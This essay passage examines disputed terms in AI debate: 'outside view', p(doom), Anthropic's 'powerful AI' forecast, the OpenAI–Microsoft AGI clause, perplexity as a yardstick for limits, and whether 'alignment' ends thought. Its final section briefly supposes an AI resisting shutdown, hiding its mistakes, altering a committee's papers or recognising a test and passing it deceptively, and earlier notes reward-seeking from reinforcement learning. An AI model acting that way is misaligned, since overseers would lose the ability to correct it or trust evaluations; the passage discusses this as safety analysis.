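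MIRI's history is hard to interpret as evidence about these habits. Its researchers had probably practised them for longer than anyone else, and they didn't get the results they wanted. But within about three years they said publicly that their favourite project had largely failed, which many research groups never do. Perhaps the habits helped with that, but Soares and Yudkowsky also believed they were short of time, which alone is a strong reason to drop a failing project.

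A fairer test, which nobody seems to have tried, would ask new researchers to define a vague concept that none of them had worked on. Half of them, chosen at random, would first practise barring words and looking for counterexamples. Judges who didn't know which researchers had practised could then count how many of the judges' own counterexamples each definition survived.

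## Disputed words in AI forecasts, contracts and policy

Forecasters, companies and governments often have to act on a word while people still disagree about what it means, whereas a researcher can spend years on a definition before anything depends on it. Sometimes they can replace the word with something more specific. But when money or legal duties depend on the word, nobody can drop it without first settling what happens to that money or those duties.

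### The outside view

"Outside view" originally had an exact meaning. Daniel Kahneman and Dan Lovallo used it in 1993 for forecasting a project from the record of similar projects, while ignoring the details of the project itself. Forecasters also call this reference class forecasting. Kahneman's example was a team writing a school curriculum, whose members expected to finish in about two years. One member then recalled that about 40% of comparable teams had given up and that none of the others had finished in under seven years. The team took eight years.

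By 2021, people who forecast AI progress were using "outside view" for much more than comparison with a reference class. In *Taboo "Outside View"*, Daniel Kokotajlo (2021) listed the uses he remembered from hundreds of conversations. They included extending a trend, averaging several methods, deferring to experts or markets, correcting for a suspected bias, and doubting a claim because it sounds like science fiction. He made a matching list for "inside view", which roughly means reasoning from how the thing in question works. Ajeya Cotra's model of AI timelines appeared on both lists. He guessed that only about 20% of uses of "outside view" still involved a reference class.

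Kokotajlo thought that weaker methods were now benefiting from the good reputation that reference class forecasting had earned. Someone who says "on the outside view, this seems unlikely" may have a dataset of past technologies or may just find the idea weird, and a listener can't tell which. Others push their forecasts later because their friends are prone to hype. They choose the size of the correction by intuition, ignore any bias in the other direction, and call the result the outside view. Kokotajlo also quoted someone who argued that people can study an AI "takeoff" (a rapid rise to superhuman ability) only from the outside view, because nobody has ever seen one. He replied that this is exactly backwards, since a method that relies on past cases works best when there are plenty of them.

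He recommended that people give up both phrases permanently and say "reference class", "trend", "analogy", "deference" or "intuition" instead.

A later reviewer on LessWrong thought this went too far. In the reviewer's experience, remembering to take the outside view often leads to better predictions, so the phrase marks a real distinction. The reviewer also pointed out that Yudkowsky's taboo procedure was meant to be temporary. People stop using a word to remember why they wanted it and to see whether more specific terms help, and then they may use it again. The reviewer added that "taboo the outside view" had become a slogan, and recalled that it had tended to make conversations worse.

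Kokotajlo called the moderate version very sensible but stood by his own. He thought they disagreed mostly about what happens in practice. Other people had told him the slogan helped, so he asked the reviewer for examples and suggested a poll.

Another reader proposed that the methods on the outside list involve looking for patterns, while those on the inside list involve looking for mechanisms. This is a reasonable distinction, and it explains why Cotra's model was on both lists, since the model combines trends in computing power with assumptions about how much computing a human-level system would need. But it doesn't restore the phrase's old authority, because knowing that a forecaster looked at patterns doesn't tell anyone whether the patterns were any good. Kokotajlo's question, "which method do you mean?", is still worth asking even if people keep using the phrase.

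### P(doom)

"P(doom)" causes similar trouble, although it looks more precise. It means the probability that AI will cause a catastrophe, and people who work on AI often ask each other for their figure. Isaac King's *Stop talking about p(doom)* (2024) lists several things the term can mean, including the chance that AI kills everyone within 5 to 10 years, the chance that it does so within 80 to 200 years, and the chance that, if somebody builds superintelligence, everyone dies soon afterward. A person who thinks superintelligence has a 50% chance of arriving this century, and a 40% chance of killing everyone if it does, could honestly answer either 40% or 20%.

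In June 2026 a critic on LessWrong repeated the complaint, having met people who thought AI might well kill 99.999% of humanity but put their p(doom) near zero because a few thousand people would survive. A p(doom) figure is as vague as "I'm worried about AI", but less obviously so. Because a percentage sounds exact, two people can compare figures without noticing that they are talking about different events.

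The critic also warned against averaging the figures. If two people privately guess that a jar holds 1,000 and 5,000 beans, their average is 3,000. If the second person sees the first guess and cautiously lowers their own to 3,000, the average falls to 2,000, because the first guess now counts more than once. People who adjust their p(doom) towards those of their colleagues distort any average of expert opinion in the same way.

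The critic thinks it would be better to ask what has changed someone's mind. A pessimist might start with odds of 99 to 1 that humanity will die out, then move to 9 to 1 after hearing about a promising alignment method. The odds have fallen by a factor of 11, which a listener can apply to their own starting odds, whatever those are. The answer "90%" sounds hopeless and leaves out this change.

A single figure also hides how much the risk depends on what people do. Someone may report a low p(doom) because they expect countries to slow down, even though they expect disaster otherwise. A listener could easily conclude that slowing down is unnecessary. Giving separate figures for slowing down and not slowing down would avoid this misunderstanding.

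*In partial defence of p(doom)* accepts many of these faults but defends the question as a quick way to locate a disagreement. An employee of an AI company who answers "less than 1%" probably needs to hear the basic arguments, while one who answers "80%" is ready to discuss what to do. When the physicist Max Tegmark and the policy analyst Dean Ball debated AI, Tegmark's figure was above 90% and Ball's was below 0.1%. Differences in definition are unlikely to explain all of a gap that large. They could easily explain the gap between 20% and 40%, so the question is a poor measurement and works best as a way to open a discussion.

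### What "powerful AI" would have to do

Forecasts about AI usually depend on a phrase like "human-level" or "general", so everyone can claim afterwards to have been right. In March 2025 Anthropic told the US government that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had described such a system as smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and able to work alone for weeks and run as millions of copies.

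In Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, from November 2025, Ryan Greenblatt turned this description into claims that people could check. He inferred that powerful AI could do the following:

- carry out AI research and development with virtually no human help, at least about as fast as people would
- do virtually all the scientific research at a typical company or laboratory that people can do remotely
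- do the vast majority of white-collar jobs that people can do remotely, though perhaps not all of them at once

He wrote that the forecast would be wrong if AI systems obviously couldn't do these things by the start of July 2027. He put the chance of powerful AI by early 2027 at about 6%.

Greenblatt also worked backwards from Anthropic's forecast to the milestones that should come first if the forecast was right and progress was fairly smooth. He set these milestones himself because Anthropic had not published any.

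| Date | What AI systems can do inside an AI company |
|---|---|
| March 2026 | Usually complete tasks that take an engineer a day |
| June 2026 | Usually complete tasks that take two weeks |
| September 2026 | Usually complete tasks that take many months |
| December 2026 | Do virtually all research engineering |
| February 2027 | Do virtually all AI research and development |

Greenblatt's main reason for doubt was a trend in data from METR, which measures how long a software task AI systems can complete half the time. METR counts a task's length as the hours a skilled person would need. The trend pointed to 16-hour tasks by the end of 2026. Greenblatt guessed that real tasks inside a company are harder, so he halved METR's figure.

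Progress was faster than that. By mid-2026 METR had found that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview could manage "at least" 16 hours, according to a text that 53AI republished. Half of that is 8 hours, or one working day, which is both the milestone for March 2026 and what Greenblatt had expected by early 2027.

The next milestone is harder to check, because even a restated forecast can be checked only as far as the available tests allow. Two weeks of work is about 80 hours, which corresponds to 160 hours on METR's tasks, and METR described Mythos Preview as already near the upper end of what it could measure without new tasks. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported for METR, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

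In early December 2026, with about seven months to go, none of the three main claims has clearly come true. Parts of Amodei's looser description have come true, since AI systems now prove theorems that mathematicians had tried and failed to prove. Anyone judging the forecast by the phrase "powerful AI" could cite those proofs to call it right, or cite some job that AI systems still do badly to call it wrong. Greenblatt's version makes both arguments harder to make. Anthropic could still reply that he misread its forecast, and he asked to be told if he had.

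### When something depends on the word

Greenblatt was free to restate the forecast, but a person arguing about whether an interrogation technique is torture is less free to reword the question, because laws against torture contain that word.

In 2013 the philosophers David Plunkett and Tim Sundell gave the name "metalinguistic negotiation" to arguments in which each person uses a word to press a view about how people *should* use it. One of their examples is a dispute over whether waterboarding is torture. Suppose one speaker says it is, because she counts any severe suffering inflicted to get information as torture, and another says it isn't, because he counts only pain as bad as that of organ failure or death. Both may know exactly what interrogators do, and each sentence may be true in its speaker's sense of the word.

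This dispute is verbal by Chalmers's test. The speakers could use his subscripts and agree that waterboarding is torture₁ but not torture₂, but they would still disagree about which of the two the law should forbid. Plunkett and Sundell conclude that people can have a real disagreement even when they mean different things by the disputed word. They disagree about how the word should be used, and they care because punishment and condemnation follow from applying it.

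An obvious objection is that people who argue about whether waterboarding is torture think they are arguing about waterboarding, not about the word "torture". Plunkett and Sundell reply that speakers don't have to know which kind of argument they are having. The idea is therefore easy to overuse, since a critic can call almost any stubborn dispute a negotiation over a word. A better sign of such a negotiation is that the outcome would affect something identifiable, such as a penalty or a payment.

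### "AGI" in the agreements between OpenAI and Microsoft

For several years, the most valuable disputed word in AI was probably "AGI" (artificial general intelligence). When Microsoft invested in OpenAI in 2019, OpenAI planned to license some of its "pre-AGI" technology to Microsoft. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This leaves open, for example, whether "most" work means most jobs or most wages, and whether a system that can't fix a pipe could qualify.

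Under an earlier contract with Microsoft, OpenAI's board alone could declare that AGI had arrived, according to Computing's *Microsoft takes 27% stake as OpenAI becomes public benefit corporation*. Microsoft could then have lost access to later models and the right to develop AGI from OpenAI's research.

Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, follows how the two companies dealt with the term. Under a 2023 agreement, which became public a year later, OpenAI would reach AGI only when it had systems able to generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. This was a sensible way to decide when Microsoft's rights should end, because it chose the point at which investors could get everything they were owed. It is absurd as a theory of intelligence, since a very popular product could earn that much without outperforming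 people at most kinds of work.

In October 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. The declaration now mattered less, because Microsoft would keep its rights to models and products until 2032 even if AGI came sooner. Its exclusive rights, however, would still end at AGI.

The current terms date from 27 April 2026, when Microsoft (2026) announced that its licence would run until 2032 and would no longer be exclusive. OpenAI pays Microsoft a share of its revenue until 2030, up to a total cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Quartz (2026) cites a source who puts the share at 20%, and reports that Microsoft no longer needs to assess whether OpenAI has reached AGI. Willison concludes that the clause no longer has any effect.

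The companies eventually did roughly what the taboo procedure recommends and replaced a disputed word with dates and amounts. Clearer thinking about intelligence would not have settled the rights that had depended on the word, so the companies had to bargain over each one. Microsoft gave up exclusivity, and OpenAI gave up the possibility of ending the payments early by announcing AGI.

"AGI" still has legal force elsewhere. When OpenAI became a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated public purpose, the attorneys general of California and Delaware obtained 20 concessions. According to the campaign Not For Private Gain (2026), the most important one requires directors to consider only OpenAI's mission when they make safety and security decisions. That mission is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity, and no date or sum of money could replace the word "AGI" in it. If directors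 decided that a dangerous system fell short of AGI, they might claim that the mission had little bearing on it, and a court or regulator would have to decide what the word covers.

### A yardstick for limits on AI

In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on evolving limits to how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people. A company would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold. The limits could loosen as safety techniques improve and people's own abilities grow (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*).

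In *People must remain in control of the future*, Downes (2026) dismissed this as a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. But a limit that moves can still bind a company if the company can't move it whenever it likes, and that depends on who decides what "smart" and "sufficient" mean.

For "smart", OpenAI has a candidate. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that companies should compare their models by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. For a text of *N* tokens,

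perplexity = 2^L, where L = −(1/N) × Σ log₂ p(token | the tokens before it)

*L* is the loss, and lower is better. Suppose a model gave the four tokens of a short text probabilities of ½, ¼, ½ and 1/16. Their product is 1/256, so encoding the text with the model takes 8 bits, or 2 bits per token. The model's perplexity is 2² = 4, as if it had given four tokens equal probability at each step. The same calculation shows how far the model could compress the text. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, thinks training better compressors underlies most progress in AI.

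A limit on perplexity would reflect gains in computing efficiency that a limit on computing power would miss. A METR employee quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) wasn't sure that perplexity was the right measure but preferred it to computing power alone, because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using computers more efficiently.

But no point on the scale corresponds to "as smart as a person". Language models became better than people at guessing the next token years ago, when they were still much worse than people at most jobs. The companies would have to pick a number and argue separately that anything beyond it is too far ahead of us.

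Four days after OpenAI's proposal, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, published the company's loss figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) and offered to work on shared measures. He calls loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks in basing a limit on it. Loss misses much of what makes models capable, because companies measure it before reinforcement learning, the stage that teaches a model to solve science problems and write code. A limit on loss would therefore push companies to do more reinforcement learning, which can make a model far more capable without changing the measured loss. This could also be bad for safety, because there is evidence that reinforcement learning can strengthen reward-seeking.

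Kaplan's remaining objection is that companies could easily game the measure. For example, a company could split each of the four tokens above in two. The model would still need 8 bits for the text, but spread over eight tokens, so the loss would fall from 2 bits per token to 1 and the perplexity from 4 to 2, although the model had not improved. Regulators could prevent this by specifying the text and counting bits per character. They would find it harder to stop a company from training on material that resembles the test.

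In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) want to limit the computing power that companies spend on making AI more capable, so they need a rule for which activities count. They assume companies will try to get around the rule, so it has to work even if companies relabel their projects. Experts also need to agree on how the rule classifies an activity, even when they disagree about whether the activity really makes AI more capable. Counting everything an AI company does would meet these requirements, but Westover and Sheffield want to leave companies free to use their remaining computing power for safety work. In doubtful cases, they would rather count a harmless activity than miss one that speeds up progress.

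They acknowledge that their boundary is an imperfect guide to what improves capabilities. This would be a fault by Davis's standard, which is that a category should predict as well as possible. But Davis's story about the engineer who widened "blegg" to earn more money shows why a rule needs a stable boundary. When people profit from moving a boundary, a cruder but fixed one may be more useful than an accurate one that they can argue their way around.

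### Whether "alignment" stops thought

The proposals to limit AI rest partly on the hope that companies will learn to align it. In *AI Alignment as a Thought-Terminating Cliche*, Fernando Borretti (2026) argues that the word "alignment" keeps people from thinking about what happens next. He thinks many people in AI share a vision in which we solve alignment, build superintelligence, and let it run the world for our benefit. By his account, when asked whether people would be powerless in such a world, they answer that an aligned AI would care about human agency. When asked what happens to democracy once the state no longer needs human labour, they say that the AIs will be in charge and, being aligned, will let nothing bad happen.

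No objection to the idea of an aligned superintelligence can succeed, because any bad outcome proves only that the AI wasn't really aligned. Borretti compares it to a plan to solve politics by finding the right dictator, who would choose the right successor, and so on forever. He thinks everyone would laugh at that plan, but that tens of thousands of influential people believe the same thing about an aligned superintelligence. He suspects the concept is incoherent and comes from wishful thinking.

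In the terms of Yudkowsky's essays, he is accusing people of using "alignment" as a semantic stopsign. The charge seems fair against the answers he describes. Without the word, the first answer becomes "an AI that respects human agency would respect human agency", which is true but gives no reason to expect such an AI. The word may also hold together a conflationary alliance, since people with very different ideas of a good future can all favour alignment.

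It doesn't follow that the concept is incoherent. "A healthy person wouldn't have that cough" is also true more or less by definition, and doctors can still test for health. Even with the plan for a perfect dictator, people understand well enough what a good ruler would do. The plan fails because they have no reliable way to find one or to guarantee a good successor.

The best reply to Borretti is that one can state in advance what an aligned system would do and then test for it. For example, an aligned assistant would let its operators shut it down in the middle of a task, would report its own mistakes when nobody else could find them, and would leave a decision to a committee even when it could quietly alter the committee's papers. A system can fail each of these tests, so once someone has written them down, the developers have to accept the results and can no longer answer every objection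 with "that's not real alignment".

Some people already use "aligned" in a way that leaves hard questions open. Altman and Brockman write that even a perfectly aligned AI might be beyond human control if it were vastly beyond human understanding. They seem to mean something closer to a system that reliably pursues the goals people intend, since their sentence wouldn't make sense if "aligned" meant that everything turns out well. Borretti's imagined opponents shift from this narrower sense, which engineers can work on, to the broader one, which includes a good outcome by definition.

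The reply has limits. People can run such tests on systems whose behaviour they can still check, but Borretti is writing about superintelligence, which might recognise a test and pass it for its own reasons. Even a perfect score would not answer his question about democracy, because an AI that does exactly what its owners intend could leave everyone else powerless. Somebody would still have to decide whose intentions it should serve.
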